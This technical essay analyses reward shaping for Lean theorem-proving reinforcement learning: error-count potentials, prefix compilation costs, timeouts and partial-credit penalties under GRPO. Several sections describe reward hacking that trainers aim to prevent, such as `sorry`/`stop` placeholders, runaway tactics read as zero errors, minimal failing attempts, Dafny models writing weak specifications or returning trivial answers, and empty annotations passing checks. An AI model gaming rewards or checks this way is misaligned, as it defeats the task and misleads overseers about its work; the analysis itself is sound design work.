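Because Lean runs tactics from top to bottom, a later tactic usually can't remove an earlier error. Backtracking is an exception. The tactic `first` tries several alternatives and uses the first that succeeds:

```
  first
    | linarith
    | nlinarith
```

`linarith` proves linear inequalities, and `nlinarith` extends it to some nonlinear ones. Suppose only `nlinarith` can prove the goal. If the text stops after the second line, the only alternative fails and Lean reports an error. Adding the third line makes `first` succeed and removes the error.

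This works because Lean restores the earlier state, including the list of error messages, when a tactic backtracks, and because it switches off error recovery inside `first`. With recovery on, a failing alternative could log its error, fill the goal with `sorry` and appear to have succeeded. In a Zulip discussion of this setting (Miller and Breitner, 2023), Miller explains that a tactic should recover from errors only when the setting allows it.

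If the trainer counts errors only where a complete tactic ends, `first` causes no problem, because all its alternatives belong to one tactic and no cut falls between them.

### Values that Lean fills in later

A proof can also leave a value open and settle it later. To prove that there is a number n equal to 3, a prover can use `apply Exists.intro` without specifying n. A later `exact rfl`, which proves that the two sides of an equation are the same, then sets n to 3.

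Lean's documentation suggests that "unsolved goals" is the only error that an open value can cause and a later tactic can remove. Later tactics are meant to fill a hole written `?x` in an expression, and it produces an error only if it is still open when the block ends. Lean is meant to fill a hole written `_` from the types around it. The tactic `refine`, which accepts a partly written proof term, allows unfilled `_` holes only under a special setting.

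Lean may postpone a decision while it processes an expression, but it must eventually either choose a best option or report an error. So if a tactic fails to fill a `_`, later tactics usually can't fill it.

### Text cut in the middle of a tactic

Language models write tokens, and most tokens end in the middle of a tactic. A model writing `exact hd` may pass through `exact h`, where `h` is undefined. A model writing `exact (hcd hc)` passes through `exact (`, which is a syntax error. The syntax error can hide type errors that Lean had already reported, so the raw error count may fall partway through a line and rise again when the line is complete.

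These counts are still functions of the prefix, so they don't break the guarantee, but the changes within a tactic are mostly noise. The trainer can avoid these changes by holding the potential constant until the tactic ends. Each prefix then gets Lean's error count after its last complete tactic, and the potential remains a function of the prefix. In the example, every token of `have hd : d := by exact hcd hc` keeps the potential from the end of the previous line.

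It is harder to tell when a tactic has ended. A line break isn't enough, because the next line may start with `<;>`, which applies a second tactic to every goal the first one produced and joins the two into one larger tactic. The trainer can be sure a tactic has ended only once the next one begins. Updating the potential one token late does no harm, as long as the rule depends only on the prefix.

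Some tactics include all the tactics that follow them. In the discussion that Massot started, Miller gives the example of `classical`, which allows classical reasoning in the tactics after it. Lean treats all of those tactics as the contents of `classical` unless they are indented differently. A trainer who waited for `classical` to end would hold the potential constant for the rest of the proof. For such tactics, it makes more sense to treat the inner tactics as separate steps.

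### Reasoning that contains no Lean code

Many provers reason at length in ordinary language before they write any Lean. *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, for instance, allows up to 16,000 tokens in training and puts the Lean code between special tags inside the reasoning. The text outside the tags contains nothing for Lean to compile.

The simplest rule is to give every prefix that ends before the first tactic is complete the same potential as the bare theorem statement. If the code takes up the last 600 tokens of a 16,000-token response, this rule gives more than 96% of the tokens the same potential. A potential based on the error count is therefore the same after a good plan as after a bad one, even though the plan may decide whether the proof succeeds.

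When a prover reasons inside Lean comments, the trainer should also hold the potential constant until a block comment ends, because a half-written one is a syntax error. A complete comment doesn't change the error count.

### Timeouts

Some tactics run for a long time, so a trainer has to set a limit. If the limit is in seconds, the same prefix may compile on an idle machine and time out on a busy one. The machine's workload then becomes part of the state, although it isn't recorded in the prefix or the prover.

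Lean measures its own limit in heartbeats, which count small memory allocations instead of seconds and so depend much less on the machine. But training code doesn't always use this limit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* stops Lean after 15 seconds. The example prompt in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* sets `maxHeartbeats` to 0, which turns Lean's limit off.

Suppose that a prefix has no errors if Lean finishes, and that the trainer counts a timeout as five errors, which gives a potential of −0.5. If the trainer compiles the prefix once and stores the result, a random timeout only adds noise, like the random potentials in Devlin and Kudenko's maze. But if the trainer compiles it twice, and only the second run times out because the machine is busy, the prefix has a potential of 0 on arrival and −0.5 on departure, and the prover gets an extra reward of 0.5.

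The hindsight count is risky even with a single compilation. If the last tactic runs too long and the trainer stops Lean, there may be no error list for any part of the proof. If the code treats a missing list as zero errors, every prefix of that proof gets the best possible potential.

A heartbeat limit can also affect the error count. Lean's documentation describes runtime errors as a way to abort elaboration, and Lean handles them at the level of the whole command. Running out of heartbeats inside a `have` step can therefore stop Lean from elaborating the rest of the theorem, whereas an ordinary mistake would affect only that step. The count still depends on the text and a fixed limit. It makes sense to use heartbeats as the normal limit and add a generous limit in seconds for emergencies.

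### What it costs to compile every prefix

Compiling each prefix from the beginning repeats a lot of work. Suppose a proof has 40 tactics that each take the same time. Compiling the finished proof runs 40 tactics, while compiling the prefix after each tactic runs 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820, or 20.5 times as many. For a group of 32 such proofs, the trainer needs 1,280 compilations instead of 32. Each compilation must also load the library, unless the trainer reuses Lean processes that have already loaded it.

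Counting errors less often requires fewer compilations. In Wang and colleagues' collection of correct proofs, the human-written solutions from one source average about 51 lines and 9 `have` steps, so compiling after each `have` takes about 9 compilations per proof, compared with 51 for compiling after each line. Many of the other proofs are too short for this to matter. Those from another source average under 3 lines, and most contain no `have`.

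Resuming from a saved state avoids most of the repetition. Lean does this when people edit proofs interactively. According to its source notes, it saves the full state after every command and restarts from the last saved state above an edit. Saving states between tactics is harder, but many built-in tactics support it. Lean compares the old and new syntax and reuses the saved results up to the first difference. A longer prefix differs from a shorter one only at the end, so Lean can reuse nearly everything. The 40 prefixes then need about 40 tactic runs, plus closing the open goals. Parsing adds little, since Mathlib files take an average of 41 milliseconds per 1,000 lines to parse.

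This reuse has limits. Adding text can change how Lean parses what came before, sometimes across several words, so Lean restarts parsing two commands back. Tactics that contain other tactics support saved states only if they are written to do so. For example, `induction` runs some of its cases more than once, and Lean turns off reuse for those cases.

Lean also restores the number of heartbeats only approximately. A prefix close to the heartbeat limit might therefore compile when Lean resumes from a saved state but fail when it starts from the beginning. The trainer should compute every error count in the same way, so that a prefix's potential doesn't depend on how Lean reached it.

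A single pass through the finished proof may be enough. After each tactic, the trainer records how many errors Lean has logged so far, instead of sorting the errors by position at the end. Lean's saved tactic states already include the messages. An "unsolved goals" error then counts only when its block ends, even though Lean reports its position as the start of the block. The trainer also has to turn off the suppression of errors after a failed parse, and count only at the ends of complete tactics. The result should normally match the sorry count and take little more compute than the compilation that produces the verdict.

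## Does a lower error count mean a proof is closer to done?

The sorry count is a valid potential, but it can reduce noise in training only if it tracks value. For a prover that can't revise what it has written, the count's only useful information about value is whether an error has occurred yet.

### A correct proof has zero errors throughout

Suppose Lean accepts a proof of 40 tactics. If we cut the proof after any tactic and close the remaining goals with `sorry`, the error count is 0, because every tactic before the cut ran without an error. The count is the same after the first tactic as after the 39th, so with Φ = −errors, every shaping reward in the proof is 0.

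Value usually rises over the same proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* models this using q, the chance that the next tactic runs without an error. The value of an error-free prefix is the product of q over the remaining tactics, so each successful tactic removes one factor. If a proof's three tactics have chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the value is 0.2 at the start, 0.25 after the first tactic, 0.5 after the second and 1 at the end.

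This is a simplification, because the later chances depend on which tactic the model writes now. The value does rise by a factor of 1/q on average over the error-free tactics the model might write next. But a particular error-free tactic can lower the value while the error count stays at 0. For example, the model might set out to prove A when the goal is "A or B" and only B is provable.

### After the first error, the value is zero

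Lean accepts a proof only if it has no errors. The model can only add text, and this doesn't remove errors Lean has logged for completed tactics. A prefix with one such error therefore has the same value as a prefix with six, which is zero.

Suppose a proof has 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors after its four tactics, and then ends. The table compares the shaping rewards from Φ = −errors with those from the value, using made-up values for the first two prefixes:

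| | Errors afterwards | Reward from −errors | Value afterwards | Reward from value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | | 0.20 | |
| Tactic 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Tactic 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Tactic 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tactic 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| End | (terminal potential 0) | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | | −0.20 |

Under the error count, tactic 4 loses as much as tactic 2, although the proof was already lost when the model wrote it.

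REINFORCE weights each choice by R − Φ(sₜ), where Φ is minus the number of errors so far. At an error-free prefix, Φ is 0, so the weight is still R. After k errors, R is certain to be 0, so the ideal weight is 0, but subtracting Φ makes it k. The error count therefore never reduces the noise in REINFORCE and adds some after every error.

GRPO also subtracts the group mean, so the error count can help. Suppose Lean accepts 20% of the group and each error lowers the potential by 0.1. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a choice made after k errors in a rejected proof has a weight of −0.2 + 0.1k. This is −0.1 after one error, 0 after two and +0.4 after six. The ideal weight is 0 in all three cases, so the error count gives the right weight only when the penalties happen to add up to the success rate.

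A better potential is 0 until the first error and −0.2 from then on. If the tenth of 40 tactics fails, the 30 tactics after it get a weight of 0 instead of −0.2. The tenth tactic keeps its weight of −0.2 because no error came before it. A trainer can get the same result without a potential by giving no weight to tactics after the first error.

The benefit is smallest on theorems the model rarely proves, where a trainer needs it most. If the model proves a theorem 1% of the time, the weights after an error are already only about −0.01. If every proof in the group fails, they are already 0.

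*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* gives some indirect support for the idea that only the first error matters. Its first-error rule treats the first failing tactic and every tactic after it as failed. The researchers also trained a version without the rule, in which a later tactic counted as sound if Lean reported no error for it. This version's solve rate on miniF2F and ProofNet was 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points lower, with 32 or 64 attempts per theorem. The researchers call the reduction significant, but it is only about two theorems per test, and the reported spreads are 0.3 to 0.9 points.

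### Exceptions in Lean

The argument is about errors that Lean logs, and a tactic can fail without Lean logging an error. According to the Lean Language Reference, `try` runs a tactic and carries on if it fails, and `any_goals` runs a tactic on every goal and fails only if the tactic fails on all of them. A prover can use either to try a tactic that might fail and still finish the proof. In a Zulip discussion from January 2026, Prinz posted a proof that contains `fail`, a tactic that always fails, and Lean accepted it. Testa explained that the surrounding construct catches the failure and then doesn't report it, apparently by accident. An error count of zero is correct in all these cases, and a trainer would be wrong to treat every failed tactic as fatal.

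The opposite case, a prefix with no errors and no chance of success, causes more trouble. The model can write `sorry` or a related tactic, `stop`. The Mathlib Manual explains that `stop` discards the rest of the proof by repeating `sorry`. The verdict used in training has to reject such proofs, so if the model writes `stop` on the second line, the prefix has a value of zero from then on, while its error count stays at 0.

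For a finished proof, the manual suggests listing the axioms the theorem depends on, since any `sorry` shows up there. This doesn't work for a prefix, because the trainer's own placeholders show up too. The simplest fix is to treat `sorry` or `stop` in the model's own text as an error.

Searching the text doesn't catch everything. *Disappearing error message* (Massot, 2026) describes a custom tactic that correctly reports an unknown variable. When Massot wrapped its code in a step that catches and rethrows errors, the message vanished and left only a `sorry`. This should rarely matter for provers that use only standard tactics, and a final axiom check would still reject the proof.

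### The count depends on layout

Even among failed proofs, the count partly measures how the model arranges its text. In this example, `constructor` splits the goal "b and c" into two goals, and `assumption` closes a goal that is already among the assumptions:

```
theorem both (a b c : Prop) (ha : a)
    (hab : a → b) (hac : a → c) : b ∧ c := by
  constructor
  assumption   -- fails: b is not an assumption
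  assumption   -- Lean does not run this line
```

The first `assumption` fails in the main block, so Lean reports one error and skips the rest. The same attempt can also prove b and c as separate facts before combining them:

```
  have hb : b := by assumption   -- fails
  have hc : c := by assumption   -- fails
  exact ⟨hb, hc⟩
```

Now Lean reports two errors, because each `have` step has its own `by` block. Both versions use the same mathematical idea and make the same mistake. With six facts instead of two, the error counts would be 1 and 6.

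A compact style can also hide how much went wrong. `constructor <;> assumption` tries `assumption` on both new goals, and the Reference states that the combination fails if `assumption` fails on either. The combination therefore fails in the same way whether `assumption` works for one goal or neither.

When training uses returns, these differences only add noise. But if a trainer credits each tactic with its own shaping reward, the version with separate facts loses 2 points and the compact version loses 1. Training would then discourage the prover from breaking a proof into lemmas, even though lemmas make mistakes easier to find.

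### Fewer mistakes are not always easier to fix

People who edit proofs may still feel that one error is better than six, because there seems to be less to fix. Having less to fix doesn't help a prover that can't revise, and a lower error count may not mean there is less to fix.

The repair dataset by Wang and colleagues offers indirect evidence. It contains 260,125 faulty proofs, made by damaging correct ones in four ways. Wang and colleagues gave models a faulty proof with Lean's error message and the goals at that point, and allowed one attempt at a repair. The table shows the share of successful repairs for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 billion parameters, and for its 8-billion-parameter version after training on the dataset:

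| Damage to the correct proof | 32B model | 8B model, trained on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| One to three tactics swapped for similar ones | 34.2% | 41.7% |
| One theorem name replaced by a similar one | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| One line rewritten | 28.5% | 18.5% |
| Everything after a chosen line rewritten, up to half the proof | 32.6% | 20.8% |

Both models did best on swapped tactics, even though swapping could introduce up to three mistakes in different places. They also did slightly better when up to half the proof was new than when only one line was. The kind of mistake seems to matter more than how much of the text it affects.

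These figures don't test the error count directly, because Wang and colleagues don't group the proofs by number of error messages. The number of messages can also differ from the number of mistakes. In their instructions for explaining swapped tactics, they warn that a proof may contain several independent failures while Lean's error reflects only the first.

### What the text before the first error is worth

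If the first error ruins a proof, the text before it might still be worth saving. The tree search by Xin and colleagues keeps that text, however many errors follow. The search can resume after any tactic in the text, not only the last, so it can discard steps that are error-free but don't lead to a proof.

Xin and colleagues compared versions of this search with simply generating more proofs from scratch. The table gives the share of miniF2F theorems solved with 25,600 and 102,400 generations per theorem:

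| Method | 25,600 generations | 102,400 generations |
|---|---|---|
| New proofs from scratch | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Search without a novelty bonus | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| Search without showing the model the current goals | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Full search | 59.6% | 62.7% |

The novelty bonus rewards the search for reaching a proof state it hasn't seen before. At the smaller budget, the search without this bonus solved no more theorems than fresh attempts did. At the larger budget, it solved about two more than fresh attempts, while the full search solved about six more.

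Error-free text therefore has some value, but reusing it helped little unless the search also had a way to choose among the error-free prefixes and the model's input included the goals. The error count can't help with that choice, since it is 0 for every error-free prefix.

### Other candidates

Other potentials try to measure how far an error-free prefix has got. The next table follows an attempt at "b and c" that puts the proofs of b and c in separate `case` blocks. It assumes that the shortest proof has three tactics and that the model gets each one right 80% of the time:

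| Text so far | Errors | Open goals | Tactics left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.51 |
| Split into b and c | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Split, then b proved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Split, then b failed | 1 | 1 | (can't be finished) | 0 |
| Split, then b and c both failed | 2 | 0 | (can't be finished) | 0 |

Unlike the error count, the number of open goals changes along a correct proof, but a correct split raises it even though the proof has advanced. It is even more misleading after a failure, because Lean closes a failed case with `sorry` and the number falls as if the model had proved that case. In the last row, both attempts have failed, yet no goals are open and the potential is at its maximum. A trainer who uses open goals therefore also has to record whether an error has occurred.

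The number of tactics left is a more direct measure of progress, but it has to be predicted. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict it. They ran a tree search on theorems from Mathlib and another collection, kept the shortest proof found for each theorem, and labelled every proof state with the number of steps remaining. Most of these proofs were very short (about 2.5 steps on average), so they sampled long proofs more heavily to raise the average to about 10.

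The model predicted the exact number of remaining steps 75.8% of the time when given the current goals and the tactics so far, and 62.5% of the time when given only the goals. A potential can use the earlier tactics because they are part of the prefix.

The average error was 3.15 steps, but about three quarters of the predictions were exact, so the others must have been wrong by about 13 steps on average. A correct tactic should raise the potential by 1, so an occasional jump of 13 would hide many steps of real progress.

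George and colleagues tested using the predictions in tree search to help choose which partial proof to extend. The original search ranked partial proofs by the probability the tactic-writing model gave them, and proved 41.4% of the test theorems. Giving the predicted steps a 20% weight in the ranking raised this to 45.2%, but ranking by predicted steps alone lowered it to 18.5%.

The predictions therefore add information, but they are a poor guide on their own. One likely reason is that the model was trained only on successful proofs, so it has no label for dead ends, which are common in a search. A trainer who scores rejected proofs would have the same problem. George and colleagues suggest using the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, but leave this to future work.

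The chance of finishing a proof depends on the model's accuracy as well as the number of steps left. With ten steps left, a model that gets each tactic right 90% of the time finishes 35% of the time, while one that is right 50% of the time finishes 0.1% of the time. If q is the chance of getting a tactic right and n is the predicted number of steps left, a trainer could use qⁿ as the potential for error-free prefixes and 0 after the first error. This potential keeps the useful part of the error count, which is whether there are any errors, and adds a measure of progress. It also has the same scale as the value.

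The potential would still be sensitive to bad predictions. With q = 0.9, predicting 13 steps too few makes the potential about four times the actual value, and a potential more than twice the actual value can add more noise than it removes.

Estimating the value directly avoids the conversion. As future work, Xin and colleagues propose a critic that evaluates incomplete proofs, which would split the final verdict into changes in value at each step. Unlike the step predictor, such a critic can learn from failed proofs. Every prefix with an error is labeled exactly 0 without sampling, so the critic only needs to learn how error-free prefixes differ from one another.

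## What happens if the finished proof's error count is paid as reward?

A simpler option for a trainer without a good potential is to compile each finished proof once and subtract a small penalty for each error. This partial credit has no shaping guarantee, because the terminal potential would differ from proof to proof, so the trainer has to justify it as a new objective.

### The new objective

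Let λ be the penalty per error. An accepted proof has no errors and earns 1, while a rejected proof with e errors earns −λe. The model's expected reward is therefore

P(Lean accepts the proof) − λ × (expected number of errors).

If the model can learn to write an accepted proof every time, the best policy is the same as before, whatever the size of λ, because an accepted proof gets a reward of 1 and no rejected proof gets more than 0.

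For a theorem the model cannot prove, the outcome reward gives every policy 0, while the new objective favors the policy that makes the fewest errors. On the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Xena describes, for example, training would teach the model to fail with one error instead of six. This could do harm because a language model uses the same parameters for every theorem, so training on this one can also change its attempts at others.

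The penalty also affects theorems that the model proves only occasionally. Suppose a serious attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves six errors, while a token attempt always fails with one error. The serious attempt earns p − 6λ(1 − p) on average, and the token attempt earns −λ. With λ = 0.1, the serious attempt earns more only if p is above 31%. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is about 5%. For a theorem that the model proves 1% of the time, the serious attempt earns more only if λ is below about 0.002.

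### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

A trainer might hope to avoid this by making λ tiny. In GRPO that doesn't work when Lean rejects the whole group. Take four rejected proofs with 1, 3, 5 and 7 errors. Their mean reward is −4λ and their standard deviation is λ√5, or about 2.24λ:

| Errors | Reward | Reward minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −λ | +3λ | 1.34 |
| 3 | −3λ | +λ | 0.45 |
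| 5 | −5λ | −λ | −0.45 |
| 7 | −7λ | −3λ | −1.34 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, as it does with tiny shaping rewards, so the advantages are the same for any λ above zero. The proof with one error gets an advantage greater than 1, which is what an accepted proof gets in an evenly split group.

The same cancellation appears outside theorem proving. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives it for a method that rewards answers for agreeing with the majority. Once all the answers agree, only a small extra reward distinguishes them. *CONCUR* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight correct responses, seven with the same secondary score and one with a slightly lower score. The lower one gets a standardised score of −2.47 however small the difference is. For a prover, the equivalent could be seven rejected proofs with two errors each and one with three.

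Once a group contains an accepted proof, the size of λ matters again. The next table gives the advantages for one accepted proof and three rejected ones:

| Penalty per error | Accepted | 1 error | 3 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | −0.53 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | −0.22 | −0.56 | −0.90 |

A small λ therefore mainly affects theorems the model rarely proves. Most groups for these theorems contain no accepted proof, and in those groups the error count alone determines the direction of the update. If one proof in a group of 32 is accepted, it still gets an advantage of about 5.6 when λ is tiny.

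Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, gives the four rejected proofs advantages of 3λ, λ, −λ and −3λ, so a small penalty stays small. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) explains that per-group division is safe for rewards of 0 and 1 but not for fractional rewards, which can differ by very little. In a group of eight with 0/1 rewards that aren't all equal, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5. In one experiment, on recommendation lists, training with fractional rewards and per-group division diverged after about 850 steps, though a version that also controlled for length trained normally. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and argues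 that it makes little difference when they are sparse and exact. An error count is a noisy measure of progress, even though the count itself is exact.

### Discarding the groups with no accepted proof

Many trainers avoid the all-rejected group by discarding it. The algorithm in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* applies the same condition to Lean proofs, requiring each group to contain at least one accepted proof and at least one rejected one.

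With such a filter, the error count acts only in mixed groups, where a small λ has a small effect. But the filter has to check Lean's verdicts. With an outcome reward, a trainer can discard groups in which all the rewards are equal. Once errors carry a penalty, four rejected proofs usually have four different rewards, so a filter that checks for equal rewards would keep the group.

Filtering on verdicts also removes the groups that partial credit was meant to make useful. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and proposes drawing more samples for hard prompts. If the model proves a theorem 1% of the time, 32 samples include a success 28% of the time, and 256 samples include one 92% of the time. Drawing 256 samples takes eight times as much generation and keeps the original objective, but it doesn't help with theorems the model never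 proves.

### Fewer errors without a better proof

Suppose a theorem needs six lemmas. One attempt states all six as `have` steps and proves four of them. The table compares it with some cheaper ways to fail, using λ = 0.1:

| Attempt | Errors counted | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six lemmas, four of them proved | 2 | −0.2 |
| `simp` alone, which fails | 1 | −0.1 |
| Six lemmas, with a parenthesis missing at the end | 1 | −0.1 |
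| `sorry` alone | 0 | 0 |
| A tactic that runs until the trainer stops Lean | 0, if the code reads a missing error list as no errors | 0 |

The attempt with four proved lemmas earns the lowest reward. If these five attempts formed a GRPO group, that attempt's advantage would be −1.60, while the `sorry` attempt and the runaway-tactic attempt would each get +1.07.

The last three rows are bugs that a trainer can fix by giving syntax errors, placeholders and timeouts the largest penalty in use. The second row is harder to fix, because `simp` is a legitimate attempt that leaves one error. A rejected proof can hardly have fewer errors than that, and the easiest way to have only one is to write very little.

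Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, observed something similar in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks programs against a formal specification. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote each program in one pass. It received 1 if the program verified, 0.1 if it only compiled (without tampering with the specification) and 0 otherwise. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan examined the outputs for five of these problems throughout training and found that they had become short and repetitive. One pattern was a drift towards templates that compile but don't verify.

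Five problems are not many, and specifications that were too weak or gave away the answer caused trouble more often than the 0.1 did. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0 and earned full reward. *Re:Form* (2025) reports a related failure in Dafny training, where a model that wrote its own specifications learned to write weak ones. A Lean prover with a fixed theorem statement can't weaken the statement, although it can still benefit from a badly formalised theorem.

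Partial credit also makes Tan's training curve harder to interpret. The starting reward of 0.022 could mean that 2.2% of programs verified, or that 22% compiled and none verified. At the peak of 0.581, between 53% and 58% must have verified, so partial credit can explain only a small part of the rise. A trainer who bases reward on error counts should plot the acceptance rate separately. For agents in grid worlds, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule that raises a warning when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%.

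### When fewer errors do mean progress

Partial credit supplies a training signal when every attempt is rejected, and the case for it is strongest when a proof consists of a fixed number of independent parts. If a proof needs ten lemmas and the model proves each one half the time, all ten succeed in about 0.1% of attempts, and only 3% of groups of 32 attempts contain an accepted proof. The number of errors still varies a good deal around its average of five. Attempts with three errors contain more correct lemma proofs than attempts with seven, so favouring them teaches the model to prove lemmas. If its success rate per lemma rises to 90%, it proves the whole theorem 35% of the time, which is often enough for the outcome reward to work on its own.

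This holds only if the model must attempt the same ten lemmas every time. If it can choose how many to state, it can lower the error count by stating fewer.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built this condition into their reward, mainly for Dafny. Dafny's verifier breaks a program and its specification into proof obligations, such as showing that an array index stays in range or that the result has a required property. Before training, Ma and colleagues count the obligations in each of five categories. A submission's score in a category is the share of these obligations left after subtracting the verifier's failures, and the partial score is a weighted average over the categories. Because the totals are fixed, the model can't raise its score by adding easy obligations. A program that doesn't compile scores 0, because its empty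 list of failures would otherwise earn a perfect score.

A fully verified program with an intact specification gets a bonus of 2, so it always scores above a partial one, which gets at most 1. The ranking of the failed programs also matters, because Ma and colleagues train with GRPO and divide by the group's standard deviation. When they weighted all five categories equally, a program with trivial annotations and no proof of its main property scored about as well as one that proved the property in a simple case, and the advantages favored the wrong programs. They corrected this by giving the main property the largest weight.

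They compared this reward with a plain 1 or 0 for a model with 35 billion parameters. The table gives the share of held-out Dafny programs that verified:

| Task | Before training | Reward of 1 or 0 | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program and its proof | 66.1% | 71.0% | 93.5% |
| Write only the proof annotations | 67.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |

The first gap is large. In both runs a second model, trained separately with the same kind of reward, helped finish the proofs, but this doesn't explain the difference, because partial credit without the helper still reached 88.7%. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, where the model learns nothing from a reward of 1 or 0. The averages don't show whether this is right, since the model started at about the same success rate on both tasks.

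Writing annotations for a given program is closer to proving a given theorem, and partial credit gained only 1.5 points on that task. Each run's figure comes from its best checkpoint on the held-out programs, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The model could also call the verifier and revise its work over up to 20 turns, which a whole-proof prover can't do.

Ma and colleagues also gave partial credit for annotations, using hidden checks that test whether the model's annotations establish the intermediate facts in a reference proof. At first they inserted these facts as extra loop invariants (statements that must stay true on every pass through a loop). Programs with deliberately empty annotations then passed most of the checks, because the verifier is allowed to assume an invariant while checking that the loop preserves it. Testing each fact separately cut these programs' pass rate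 by roughly two thirds.

### Why this is harder in Lean

In Dafny, the specification and program produce a list of obligations before the model writes any proof, whereas a Lean theorem usually starts with one goal. If the total is fixed at one, the share of obligations met is either 0 or 1, the same as the outcome reward. Most of the errors in a longer Lean proof come from lemmas the model chose to state, so the model controls the total number of obligations as well as the number that fail.

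Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, stops at the first error, as *RAIN* (2026) explains, so an ordinary compilation reports one error for every faulty proof. Every rejected proof would then earn −λ. GRPO gives the same advantages for any two reward values as long as accepted proofs get the higher one, so the penalty would have no effect. *RAIN* collects more errors by temporarily skipping the rest of a failed branch, and stops collecting when later messages become unreliable. It uses these errors to help a model repair proofs. If their count were used as a reward, the reward would depend on the skipping rule as well as the proof.

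A learned judge could score failed proofs instead, but current models are weak judges. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of Lean proofs, one correct and one incorrect, and asked them to pick the correct one. An answer counted only if it was right with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.8%, and the best specialised prover scored 24.4%. Lean already separates accepted proofs from rejected ones, but partial credit requires ranking the rejected ones, which is probably harder.

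### What Lean provers have been paid for

Several Lean provers have been trained with rewards close to the verifier's accept-or-reject verdict. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one reward for any accepted proof and one penalty for any other, whether the cause was a type error, an unsolved goal or a timeout. They trained with GRPO on groups of 32, so the size of the penalty made no difference to the advantages. They also ignored warnings, such as those about redundant steps, so `sorry`, which Lean reports as a warning, would need a separate check.

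The next table gives the results for the three bonuses on accepted proofs in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, which also trains the model to revise a failed proof. The figures are the share of miniF2F theorems solved with 32 attempts each, starting from a model that solved 63.1%:

| Reward for an accepted proof | Solved | Difference in theorems (of 244) |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 68.4% | |
| Plus the number of tactics | 69.2% | +2 |
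| Plus the average power of the tactics | 68.0% | −1 |
| Plus the reduction in open goals | 67.2% | −3 |

Differences of one to three theorems are too small to rank the rewards. The researchers concluded that a reward based only on success or failure was enough, but they thought finer rewards deserve more work. Every rejected proof gets the same reward regardless of its errors, so the experiment doesn't test partial credit for failures.

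The tactic bonus also conflicts with the text's stated preference for proofs with fewer tactics, because the printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, with a weight of 1. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a group contains two accepted proofs, with 5 and 25 tactics, and two rejected ones. The rewards are 6, 26, 0 and 0, with a mean of 8, so the short accepted proof gets a negative advantage. If the code follows the formula, training would sometimes discourage a correct proof because it is short, even though accepted proofs always get a higher reward than rejected ones.

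Ren, Shao and colleagues (*DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025) also used a reward of 1 or 0 as the main signal, and trained only on theorems that their model could already sometimes prove. Their model plans a proof as a list of lemmas before writing it, but the finished proofs often departed from the plan. Early in training, they therefore added a consistency reward that penalised proofs unless every planned lemma appeared as a `have` step. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps, but they give no figure.

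The consistency reward discourages the prover from leaving out lemmas, which an error penalty would encourage. It can also change which accepted proof gets the most reward, since a short proof that ignores the plan is still correct, but Ren and colleagues used it only in the early steps. A trainer could go further and reward the model for the share of planned lemmas it proves, which would resemble the fixed obligations in Dafny. The plan would have to come from outside the prover, which could otherwise get the reward by planning trivial lemmas.

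## Are tactic-level rewards from Lean potential-based?

Lean reports where a proof fails, so a trainer can score its tactics one at a time instead of penalizing the whole proof for its errors. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Minsu Kim and Se-Young Yun train provers this way and interpret the scores as an approximation of potential-based shaping. The scores are not potential-based, because the same tactic after the same prefix can score 1 or −0.05, depending on how the proof ends. But since most of each score depends on whether Lean accepts the whole proof, training on the scores usually favours the same choices as an outcome reward.

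### How a tactic's score becomes a training weight

Kim and Yun split each finished proof into tactics, ordered by where they begin in the text. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. If Lean rejects it, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and everything after it score −0.1.

They then subtract the group's acceptance rate from each score and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so it determines what kind of step comes next. All other tokens get only the GRPO advantage.

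In a group of four proofs with one accepted, the acceptance rate is 0.25 and the weights are:

| | GRPO advantage | Score minus 0.25 | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic in the accepted proof | 1.73 | 0.75 | 2.48 |
| Tactic before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
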